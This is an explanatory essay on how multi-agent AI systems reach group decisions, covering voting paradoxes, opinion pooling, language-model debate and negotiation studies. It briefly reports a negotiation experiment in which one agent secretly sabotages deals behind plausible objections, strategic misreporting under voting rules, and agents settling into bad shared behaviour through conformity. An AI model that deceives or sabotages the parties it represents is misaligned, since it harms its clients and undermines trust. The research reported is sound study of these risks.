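For a vehicle, the simplest solution is to give up continuity and decide beforehand that a tie between east and west is settled as east. When the reports are close to a tie, an agent could then reverse the vehicle's direction by misreporting slightly. Alternatively, the designers could allow only headings within an arc of less than half the compass. Adding the arrows works there because the arc has no hole, but an agent can't report that its client needs to go in a direction outside the arc.

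### The discursive dilemma

Voting can also produce contradictions when agents judge several connected questions. Suppose A, B and E all accept that the operators should open the emergency gates if and only if a flood is coming and the main spillway is blocked. They disagree about the facts.

| | Is a flood coming? | Is the spillway blocked? | Open the gates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
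| B | No | Yes | No |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for opening the gates and rejects the conclusion, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all individuals alike, and decide each question in the same way, using only the individuals' answers to that question. No such rule always gives a complete and consistent set of group judgements when the questions are connected as they are here.

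The gates open if the operators take votes only on the two facts and work out the action from the results, but stay shut if they take a vote only on the action. The three agents have the same goal and views in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on which questions the operators ask.

Averaging probabilities avoids the contradiction. If the agents are certain of their answers, the average probability is two-thirds for a flood, two-thirds for a blocked spillway and one-third for both together, which is consistent. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) proves that a weighted average of agents' probability distributions is always a valid distribution. With equal weights, averaging also treats all the agents alike, and if they all consider the same answer the most likely, that answer also has the highest average probability.

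The contradiction returns if the operators turn each average into a yes or a no at 50 per cent, but they don't need to do that. A one-third chance of a flood with a blocked spillway may justify opening the gates, depending on how much damage each mistake would do, judged by the clients' goals.

Averaging probabilities has its own flaw, however, because it can imply that two events are related when every agent believes they are unrelated. Suppose two agents agree that floods and blockages are unrelated, but one gives each a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. Their probabilities for both together are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. But the average probability for each event is 0.5, so if the two were unrelated, the probability of both would be 0.25.

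### Proportional rules and lotteries

If the five clients of the dam vote on the release every day and their preferences never change, majority voting always gives 30 and E's client never gets anything closer to 80. Proportional rules give a group of voters influence in proportion to its size. They work most easily when there is something to divide, such as the school budget that Renault and Trannoy describe, or when there are several winners.

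*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) applies the idea to public rankings of language models, which often rely on users' choices between pairs of answers. The principle is that a large, cohesive faction should be fairly represented in the outcome. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer each of models *a*, *b* and *c* to any of *d*, *e* and *f*, and the other 40 per cent have the opposite preference. Ranking by majority puts *a*, *b* and *c* in the top three places, while a proportional ranking would give one of those places to a model that the minority likes.

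Even when a group can choose only one outcome, a minority may have the right to exclude some options. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives (2026)* recommends such a right for the Habermas machine, which uses a language model to draft statements meant to express a group's common ground. The system samples 16 drafts, predicts how each member would rank them and keeps the winner under the Schulze method. The members then rank four of these winning statements, and the same method selects the final one. Minorities tend to have some influence on the result, but the paper calls for a guarantee that holds in every deliberation.

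The proposed guarantee is the proportional veto core. With *n* voters and *m* options, a group of *k* voters can veto *mk*/*n* options, rounded up, minus one. An option is outside the core if some group can use its vetoes to leave only options that every member of the group prefers to it.

Suppose the dam's operators consider releases of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80, and any group of agents can veto as many releases as it has members. E can exclude 20, and A can exclude 80. A and B together can also exclude 60, and with C's help they can exclude 50. That leaves 30 and 40 as the core. In Moulin's "voting by veto", which always selects from the core, the agents take turns to strike out a release. If each strikes out the one furthest from what its client wants, the order A, B, C, D, E leaves 40 and the reverse order leaves 30. E can prevent its worst outcome, but it can't get anything close to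 80.

A lottery can give E a chance of its favourite outcome. The simplest version draws one agent at random and adopts its proposal. This is strategy-proof, meaning no agent gains by lying, because an agent's proposal counts only if that agent is drawn. Gibbard proved in 1977 that when voters strictly rank at least three options, random draws of this kind, with equal or unequal chances, are the only strategy-proof lotteries that never pick an option everyone considers worse than another. E's client would get a release of 80 one time in five, but the expected total loss would be larger than with the mean.

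Other lotteries do less for minorities. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) mentions maximal lotteries, which other researchers have proposed for combining people's feedback on AI systems. We can compare two lotteries by drawing an option from each and counting how many voters prefer one to the other. A lottery is maximal if, on average, no other lottery beats it in this comparison. At the dam, the maximal lottery picks 30 with certainty, because 30 beats every other release.

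If the possible sites for the charging station are the centroid, P, Q and R, the maximal lottery gives P, Q and R a one-third chance each. This treats the agents equally, but each agent's expected distance from the station is 6.2 km, compared with 5.8 km at the centroid, which the majorities reject.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) instead treats a lottery as acceptable to an agent if it gives that agent an expected utility at or above a set threshold. Once a system has learned each agent's utilities and threshold, it can use linear programming to find a lottery that everyone accepts or show that none exists. If none exists, finding the lottery that the most agents accept is computationally intractable in general.

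### Voting and consensus among language-model agents

Language-model debates rarely use averaging to reach an answer. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) found that 46.4 per cent of systems use majority vote, 20.6 per cent use consensus and 4.1 per cent use averaging, which requires numerical answers. Experiments have therefore mostly compared voting with consensus, on questions with a known answer.

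*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision protocols. Three agents, each with a different expert persona, discussed questions from six datasets. In the four voting protocols, they talked for three rounds and then voted. In the three consensus protocols, they revised a shared answer until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed. With the small model Llama 3 8B, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 percentage points on reasoning tasks but trailed it by an average of 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. The researchers left approval voting out of these averages because the agents approved so many answers that the vote often had no winner.

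The results differ widely between datasets, and the headline figures don't show this. The table gives voting's average score minus consensus's, in percentage points, for the small model and a larger one.

| Dataset | Type | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | −4.9 | −2.6 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning | +13.1 | +13.5 |
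| StrategyQA | Reasoning | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | +26.4 | −1.3 |

Almost all of voting's lead on reasoning came from two datasets, MuSR and SQuAD 2.0. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, the smaller model failed to follow the instructions under consensus. The larger model followed them, and voting's lead disappeared. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, voting kept its lead, but consensus did better on the questions that had no answer. With the larger model, voting's average lead on reasoning shrank to 4.4 points and consensus's lead on knowledge shrank to 0.7.

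Voting also took more rounds of discussion than consensus, 3.38 on average against 1.42, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decision method. Independence among the agents seems to have mattered at least as much as the protocol. On StrategyQA, adding a blind round, in which every agent answers before seeing anyone else's answer, raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. A stricter version for voting, in which the agents saw one another's solutions but had no discussion, raised accuracy by 7.4 points.

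These models are now far behind the best available, and newer studies do not support a simple division between knowledge and reasoning. In *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three agents answered yes-or-no questions about Japanese law. Consensus scored 3.7 and 3.4 points higher than voting with two models of 30 billion parameters or more, but 2.1 and 4.0 points lower with two models of 8 billion. Each test had about 100 questions or fewer, so these differences amount to only a few questions. With the strongest model, taking the most common of three answers from a single agent beat both protocols, and the weakest model did better without any debate.

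Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, made a cleaner comparison by applying different protocols to the same debates. They also tested a stopping rule based on entropy, which measures how widely the agents' answers are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents that give answer *i*. The debate stops when *H* falls below a threshold that rises with the number of agents. For questions with four options, three agents have to be unanimous, but seven can stop at a split of four to three.

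No protocol was best in every test. With five agents on MMLU, unanimity did best for one small model and for a mixed group. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the entropy rule generally did best with seven agents. An early majority vote did best on StrategyQA, and on questions about contracts a single agent beat the debates. For agents with a shared goal, whether to use voting, consensus or neither depends on the task, the model and the size of the group.

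### Tests with conflicting goals

If clients want different things, there is no correct answer to score a protocol against. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated? (2026)* points out that when different rules support different joint actions for the same preferences, choosing the rule is part of the decision. In tests of three language models making recommendations to groups, whether the models committed to a joint recommendation depended strongly on whether the users had kept the choice of rule or delegated it.

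In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, Qiu and Gill (2026) studied a mild conflict among four agents that tutored simulated students. All four aimed to help the students learn, but each had its own priority: breaking the task into steps, correcting misconceptions, keeping up motivation or prompting reflection. The agents proposed replies, criticised one another's proposals without knowing who had written them, revised their own and voted.

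The voting rule affected whose proposals won. When agents could spread 25 points across the proposals, the agent that prompted reflection won 113 of 236 turns. When they ranked the proposals, it won 43 of 223. The motivation agent won between 11 and 17 per cent of turns under all four rules, well below an equal share. This may fairly reflect the quality of its proposals, since voters couldn't see which agent had made each one. Qiu and Gill did not include a consensus protocol.

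Forster and colleagues report that Uchoa and others compared discussion mediated by a language model with a formal social choice rule. Mediation could favour marginalised groups, whereas the rule tended to maximise overall utility. The comparison covered only one rule, and another could have given a different result.

Human groups have had problems with both consensus and voting. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, recounts a 1994 study of a citizens' task force on a disputed public housing proposal. In its first year the group worked by consensus, which took a long time and left some members dissatisfied. In the second year it required a two-thirds majority. Members felt they had more influence, but some undermined the votes by strategically staying away.

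The most direct test with conflicting goals is *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). Three agents, all running GPT-4.1, each tried to get the best payoff for a different group. After the agents exchanged proposals, one of them put a single plan to a vote. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff. In the 12 games with conflicting interests, exactly one of the eight plans made all three groups better off than the fallback.

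Ali ran each game under two message conditions, which gave 24 votes for each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 plans passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. When all three agents had to vote yes, only two plans passed, and both benefited everyone. The other 22 votes ended in the fallback, mainly because the agent in charge of the ballot had not offered the plan that would have helped all three groups.

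A second experiment, with Qwen3-Next-80B, shows how much the outcome depends on which plan is put to a vote. In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second agent asked for a plan that gave them 51, 58 and 60, but the first agent proposed one that gave them 77, 33 and 71, and the second agent voted it down. Majority rule would have passed the proposed plan, which also had the higher total, 181 points to 169. The Nash product favours the plan that the second agent requested.

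In all 60 games of Ali's final experiment, the agent that stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. The proposer offered such a plan in only 6 games. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Choosing at random would have produced about the same number, because two of the four plans on each menu benefited everyone.

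## How do language-model agents reach agreement?

Unlike an agent in an averaging algorithm, a language-model agent has no set rule for changing its position. It reads the other agents' messages and writes a reply that depends on its training and instructions, so researchers have to run groups of agents to find out what they do. When the agents have nothing at stake, they often average their positions or join the majority, though some groups drift towards an answer that the underlying model already favours. When each agent has its own goal, groups agree anywhere from almost never to almost always, depending on the model, the instructions and whether the agents take notes.

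### Agents told to gather

*Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the early experiments. Agents running GPT-3.5 started at random positions between 0 and 100. In each round, every agent saw the others' positions, briefly explained its reasoning and chose a new position. In 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, most groups finished close to the average of their starting positions.

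The agents usually moved straight to the average of their positions, although they sometimes left their own position out of the calculation. The prompt told them "you all need to gather at the same position" but didn't tell them to average. Chen and colleagues took the averaging as a sign that the agents were considerate and cooperative. But averaging is an obvious way to follow the instruction, and no position was better for any agent than another, so the result is little evidence of whether the agents would compromise if they had something to lose.

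Two agents that each moved to the other's position swapped places indefinitely, as DeGroot agents do if each puts all its trust in the other. When the researchers told one of two agents to be extremely stubborn and the other to be suggestible, the stubborn agent hardly moved and the suggestible one moved to join it. With several stubborn agents in a group of ten, the group could split into clusters. In one run, an agent wrongly concluded that all the others were about to move to 81 and went there itself, and the others gradually followed.

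The final value varied less from run to run in larger groups. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that extra agents even out one another's errors. The smaller variation may be partly arithmetic, since an average of eight random numbers varies less than an average of two.

### Testing the DeGroot model

Later work has compared language models with the classical theory more directly. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues had 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. They told each agent its starting position (for, neutral or against) and how much weight to give its own view. Each agent read only its neighbours' messages. A separate model scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

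The DeGroot model predicted the speed of agreement well. In theory, the number of rounds in which disagreement halves is about

ln 2 / (−ln |*λ*₂|),

where *λ*₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the trust weights. An eigenvalue of 0.9, for example, gives about 6.6 rounds. The measured times closely matched this formula.

The model, which weights each starting opinion by the agent's influence, failed to predict what the agents would agree on. Its forecasts missed the final opinions by an average of 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecasts were right 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The topic affected the final opinions much more than the starting opinions did. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted towards supporting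 it.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which lets agents stay attached to their starting positions, fitted the experiments of Abedini and colleagues much better. This may be because their honest agents started from answers the language model had chosen itself, whereas Yazici and colleagues assigned opinions that the model might not favour. An agent that represents a client is also assigned its position. If the dam's five agents all ran a language model that leaned towards cautious releases, they could settle on a low figure that depended little on what their clients had asked for.

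Compromise may be one of these leanings. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, had groups of 18 agents exchange opinions in random pairs to decide how much funding an item should get. The agents had no clients and no stake in the decision. When Llama 3 agents started evenly split between full, partial and no funding for a neutral "Thing A", 97 per cent ended up favouring partial funding. When the item was "destructive bombs", 66 per cent still did. The agents raised ethical concerns about bombs but also looked for a midpoint, which was partial funding. With Mistral, a smaller model, by contrast, about 91 per cent of agents ended up giving the neutral item nothing or declining to name an amount.

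A designer can also impose an averaging rule on the agents. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), seven agents judged whether news claims were true. The rule combined each agent's answer with its neighbours' answers, weighted by how confident each agent said it was. When the rule gave equal weight to an agent's own answer and each neighbour's, groups running GPT-4o took 5.7 rounds to agree if each agent had two neighbours and 3.8 if it had six. Groups agreed even sooner when the rule gave neighbours no weight. The rule alone could not have changed an agent's answer in that setting, so something else must have brought the agents together.

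### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed the instruction to agree. Their groups started evenly split between two meaningless opinions, labelled with random letters. Agents were picked at random, one at a time, shown a list of everyone else's opinions and asked which one they wanted to support. They had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing.

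Let *m* be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. The researchers found that the chance of an agent choosing the first opinion was approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1].

The tanh function rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so the chance rises from near 0 to near 1 as the first opinion gains support. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, sets how steep the rise is. If 50 agents are split 30 to 20, *m* is 0.2. An agent then joins the majority 50 per cent of the time if *β* = 0, about 60 per cent if *β* = 1, and about 77 per cent if *β* = 3.

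At *β* = 1, agents join a slim majority about as often as they would by copying someone at random, so the majority has no tendency to grow. Above 1, the majority tends to grow, but the group may still never become unanimous. Even when everybody else agrees, an agent disagrees with probability of about *e*^(−2*β*). For a group of *N* agents to become unanimous quickly, this probability has to be below roughly 1/*N*, so *β* must be above ½ ln *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

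In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, and those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, *β* falls as groups get larger, so each model has a critical group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *β* was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against slim majorities.

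It is unclear why the majority force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements and attributed the decline to perception. Agents followed a three-to-one majority every time, whatever the group's size, but had more trouble telling which side was slightly ahead when the list of opinions was longer. De Marzo and colleagues, however, found no major difference in the models' performance on simple counting tasks as lists got longer, and think the social setting and the prompt matter. If perception is the cause, giving each agent a tally of the opinions should remove much of the limit.

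The result depended on the labels being meaningless. When the researchers called the opinions "Yes" and "No", the models preferred "Yes" so strongly that agents did not reliably follow even a unanimous group. Real options also have meanings, so agents' preferences among them may matter more than the majority's opinion.

*Science Advances* published the study in 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the study shows a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The agents had no correct answer to find, and none had information that the others lacked. He also described later work in which agents that behaved well individually settled into bad shared behaviour through conformity alone, and continued it after the researchers reversed the conditions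 that had caused it.

### Settling on a number

Agents told to agree do not always do so. In the number game that Berdoz and colleagues designed, 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without a hostile agent ended in valid consensus. The rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with 16. Most failures were timeouts.

In Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, the agents had to agree on a number that one of them had started with, so an average rarely counted as valid, although it would have been a success in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Berdoz and colleagues found that few groups stopped on an invalid number, but this requirement may have contributed to the timeouts. The researchers asked the agents in every round whether they had agreed on a valid starting number, and a group that had settled on an average could correctly have answered no until time ran out.

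Groups of Qwen3-14B agents reached valid consensus in 75.4 per cent of runs when the prompt did not mention hostile agents, and in 59.1 per cent when it warned that there might be some, although there were none. The difference between models was larger, with Qwen3-14B succeeding in 67.4 per cent of runs overall and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Both are small models, so these results are a poor guide to how the best current models would perform.

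### Measuring agreement and accuracy separately

In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested much stronger models, three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and three from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family. The agents shared the goal of working out how many workers a business needed in each of three roles. Each agent held one private fact, and they exchanged messages for ten rounds.

Gao measures how far apart a group is by the average distance of its members' positions from their centroid. For the dam's five proposals, whose mean is 40, this spread is 16. The spread falls to zero whether all the agents move to 40 or all move to 90, so it doesn't measure whether their answer is good. Gao therefore scores agreement and accuracy separately. A group counts as agreeing if its members' final estimates for every role are within one worker of each other. It counts as accurate if the median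 estimate for every role is within one worker of the answer that follows from all the facts.

Averaging could not solve some of these problems. Suppose a business normally needs 10 workers, and each of four agents knows about a different new contract that requires two more. Each agent first estimates 12, so the average is 12, but the right answer is 18. The agents can reach it only if they learn about one another's contracts.

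In the first task, four agents had to add up separate facts. In the second, six agents also had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. Each row of the table covers 240 runs.

| Task | What agents shared | Accurate | In agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up facts | Estimates and explanations | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Adding up facts | Estimates only | 3.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
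| Reconciling facts | Estimates and explanations | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Reconciling facts | Estimates only | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

When agents explained themselves in the first task, they agreed because they had found the answer. Of their moves, 51.5 per cent brought them closer to what the shared facts implied but not to the other agents' positions, and only 3.8 per cent did the reverse. In the second task, 30 per cent of the groups that shared explanations had an accurate median but still disagreed. When agents shared only estimates, 15.4 per cent of groups agreed on a wrong answer.

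Gao never asked the agents to agree and told them that the group's decision would be a median, so they had no need to agree. Their low agreement rates therefore do not mean that these models are bad at coordinating. On the second task, with explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups were accurate and in agreement in all 40 runs, while none of the GPT-5.6 models managed this in more than five.

### Private payoffs and a hidden blocker

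Experiments with conflicting goals are much rarer than tests with one right answer. Researchers can take thousands of factual questions, with their answers, from existing datasets, but to test a conflict they usually have to invent the parties, what each of them wants and what happens if they fail to agree. Apart from Ali's three-agent games, the evidence here comes from three regulatory disputes, 100 test dilemmas and 40 scenarios with the same five parties, and none of the studies involved real clients.

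In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over projects such as a drone delivery service. A deal settled five issues with four options each, so there were 1,024 possible deals. Each agent privately scored the options and knew what it would get without a deal. The agents took turns proposing deals, and the first proposal to get four of the five votes won. If none passed within 15 rounds, each agent got its no-deal payoff.

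One party secretly wanted the talks to fail and had to hide this behind plausible objections. The other four could pass a deal without it, and every scenario had several deals that each of the four would find at least as good as no deal. In the main set of scenarios, the researchers told two of the four to bargain hard. The table shows how often each model reached a deal, with and without private reasoning before it answered.

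| Model | Games that ended in a deal | Deals in which a party accepted less than its no-deal payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning had the highest agreement rate, but in about two-thirds of its deals at least one party would have been better off walking away. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed nearly as often and almost never made such deals. An agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of success unless it is reported with the clients' payoffs.

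Grok and Gemini with reasoning had the opposite problem. Their hard bargainers turned down between 72 and 81 per cent of the proposals that were at least as good for them as no deal. They had some reason to hold out, because the scenarios required them to concede the most. Even a hard bargainer's best mutually acceptable deal was about 17 points out of 100 below its ideal, while the other two honest parties had to give up almost nothing.

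Sarker and colleagues then had the agents rate one another's trustworthiness after each game and use the ratings in the next. The agents usually identified the blocker within five games, but this did not significantly raise the number of deals. In many failed games, one hard bargainer joined the blocker in narrowly defeating a deal that every honest party could have accepted. The hard bargainer usually distrusted the blocker by then, but it almost never realised that, with the blocker refusing, its own vote was decisive.

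In a second set of scenarios with only one hard bargainer, instructions on how to use the ratings raised Grok's agreement rate from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent and the honest parties' average gain over no deal by more than 40 per cent. Gemini benefited less, although it judged the other parties more accurately.

When agents chose their own criteria for trust, they gave most weight to a party's consistency and willingness to compromise. These criteria work against a saboteur, but an honest party whose client cannot accept the available deals would also seem unwilling to compromise. A group that learns to build deals without the least trusted party could exclude that client.

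### Negotiating before an authority decides

In some negotiations, an outside authority imposes a decision if the parties don't reach one. Andric (2026) simulated such negotiations in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, basing them on negotiated rulemaking, in which a US agency invites the affected parties to negotiate a regulation before adopting it. Five agents bargained over limits on banks' trading or over who should lose power in an electricity shortage. On each turn, one agent supported, opposed, conceded, made a counter-proposal or left. After 15 turns, the authority decided whatever they had not settled.

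The authority decided in 314 of the 315 runs in which the agents kept no structured notes. Turning on the models' reasoning did not change this result, though it sometimes made the talks look more promising. DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning softened their positions in 93 per cent of the electricity negotiations but never reached agreement. GPT-5.2 agents with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn of every run.

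Agreement became common once the agents wrote short private notes on each turn about their own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, their opponents and the open issues. With these notes, 141 of 180 runs ended in what Andric counts as agreement. Giving agents a ready-made summary of similar information had no effect, and neither did letting them keep more general notes.

The agents faced no penalty for leaving the decision to the authority, so refusing to concede might have been sensible. Andric therefore ran the trading dispute with simple scripted agents. Agents that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Agents that never conceded, or conceded only after another agent had, never reached agreement. Some agent had to concede first, and without notes the language models rarely concluded a negotiation.

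These figures need care, because a run counted as a compromise if at least two parties kept making concessions towards the end. Only five of the 180 runs with notes ended in nearly unanimous support, so most of the agreements fell short of consensus. The parties also had no numerical payoffs, so it is impossible to tell who gained or whether a client would have done better under the authority's decision. Real negotiated rulemaking reaches full consensus in about a third of cases, according to research Andric cites. His agents did not resemble human negotiators, with or without notes.

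### Training agents to compromise

Developers can also train a model to reach agreement more often. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-14B discuss moral and practical dilemmas from opposed points of view, such as cutting costs and maximising quality. Another model judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan within seven turns. If they had, the judge scored the final answer from 0 to 5 for how well it promoted "collective agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they had not agreed, the reward was zero.

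During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A different model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's way of resolving conflicts to the original model's in 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons, depending on how the models generated their answers.

The high starting rate is unsurprising, because the researchers told each agent to take the other's objective into account and neither had a client who would lose from a bad plan. Refusal could also never earn a higher reward than agreement, unlike in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, where a party should refuse a deal that is worse for it than no deal. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and suggest measuring how well the final plans satisfy both agents' objectives.

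In one of their own examples, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which somebody else is in prison. One agent defends the client's confidentiality and the other argues for justice for the innocent prisoner. The trained model's solution is for the therapist to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, which, according to its answer, will free the prisoner and keep the client's trust. But if the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between breaking confidentiality and leaving an innocent person in prison.

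## What happens to a warning that only one agent can give?

When only one agent has seen evidence of danger, averaging its estimate with those of agents that haven't looked weakens the warning, and a majority vote discards it. Whether the group still acts depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. A group that knows what each agent has seen can do much better, because agents that haven't looked have no evidence to add.

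### One inspection and four base rates

Suppose the dam's five clients now want the same thing, and their agents disagree only about whether the dam is about to fail. All five agents report honestly. A, B, C and D have not inspected the dam, so each puts the risk at 1 per cent, the base rate for dams of this kind. E has inspected it and found a crack, so E puts the risk at 90 per cent.

The arithmetic mean of the five figures is 18.8 per cent. The group could also average the log-odds. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 1 per cent is 1 to 99 and 90 per cent is 9 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are about −4.60 and 2.20. The average over the five agents is −3.24, or a probability of about 3.8 per cent. In a majority vote, "safe" wins by four to one. A trimming filter would discard E's figure and leave 1 per cent.

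A Bayesian, someone who uses Bayes' rule to revise probabilities from evidence, would say 90 per cent if she trusted E's judgement and knew that the other four had seen nothing. E started from the same base rate as everyone else, so its 90 per cent already reflects everything the others know.

The dilution gets worse as the group grows. If only one of *n* agents has looked, the arithmetic mean is 1 + 89/*n* per cent. With 100 agents it falls to 1.9 per cent, although the extra 95 have learned nothing about the dam.

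### When does a diluted warning still lead to action?

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed failure cost *M*, and suppose that opening the emergency gates always prevents a failure. If the risk is *p*, waiting costs *pM* on average and opening the gates costs 1 − *p*. Opening them is therefore better when

*p* > 1/(1 + *M*).

The threshold is 20 per cent if a missed failure costs 4, about 4.8 per cent if it costs 20, and about 2 per cent if it costs 50.

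| Method | Group's estimate | Open if *M* = 4? | Open if *M* = 20? | Open if *M* = 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Safe" | No | No | No |
| Average of log-odds | 3.8% | No | No | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 18.8% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bayesian who knows who looked | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At *M* = 4, the arithmetic mean falls just over one percentage point short of the threshold, but the mistake is large. If the true risk is 90 per cent, the average loss is 3.6 from waiting and 0.1 from opening the gates.

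Voting directly on whether to open the gates does not help. If each agent compares its own estimate with the threshold, the four that haven't looked all vote no when *M* is below 99 and yes when it is above 99, so E's warning never changes the result.

High stakes can offset the effect of averaging, but only in a small enough group. At *M* = 50, the average of log-odds falls below the threshold once there are ten agents, and the arithmetic mean once there are 93. The operators could lower the threshold to compensate, but they would need to know how many agents had looked to decide how far to lower it.

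The threshold also depends on the clients' goals. Two clients who agree that the risk is 10 per cent may still disagree about whether to open the gates, because a flood of released water would ruin one and barely affect the other.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

The two averages are examples of general methods for combining probabilities. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), a handbook chapter, reviews three of these methods. Linear pooling takes the arithmetic average of the probabilities, geometric pooling takes their geometric average, and multiplicative pooling multiplies the probabilities. Linear and geometric pooling can give agents different weights, which must sum to 1.

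Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, raises each agent's probability to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1 across all possibilities. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging the log-odds.

Under linear pooling, the group's probability for an event depends only on the agents' probabilities for that event. The operators can split "the dam fails" into "it fails tonight" and "it fails later", average each one, and get the same total as if they had averaged "the dam fails" directly. Logarithmic pooling lacks this property, so its result can depend on how finely the operators divide the possibilities.

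Logarithmic pooling does preserve the effect of shared evidence. Suppose all five agents feel a tremor that is ten times as likely if the dam is failing as if it is sound, whatever E's inspection found. The tremor multiplies each agent's odds of failure by ten. The logarithmic pool comes to 28.2 per cent whether the agents update before or after pooling. The linear pool comes to 69.8 per cent if they pool first and 27.1 per cent if they update first. Linear pooling can also make events seem related when every agent considers them unrelated, as with the floods and blockages earlier.

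Logarithmic pooling also has a serious weakness. If one agent with nonzero weight puts the risk at exactly zero, the pooled risk is zero too, unless another puts it at exactly one, in which case the formula is undefined. A single overconfident agent could therefore cancel E's warning.

Neither method can give a figure outside the range of the agents' own figures. This limit is sensible if the agents have all interpreted the same evidence and differ only because of their errors, but wrong if they have separate pieces of evidence, which should add up. E's inspection raised the odds of failure from 1/99 to 9, a factor of 891. The logarithmic pool uses only the fifth root of that factor, about 3.9, because the four agents without evidence have four-fifths of the weight.

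Giving E all the weight would solve the problem here, but weights usually reflect how competent each agent is in general. E, which happens to be the only agent that looked, may be no more competent than the others.

### Adding up independent evidence

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a multiplicative rule called Upco. In its simplest form, an agent multiplies its own odds by the odds that each of the others reports. In one example, a doctor who is 97 per cent confident in a drug dosage learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96 per cent confident in it. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence, but Upco raises it to about 99.8 per cent, because the colleague's answer is further evidence that the dosage is correct. The paper calls this effect synergy.

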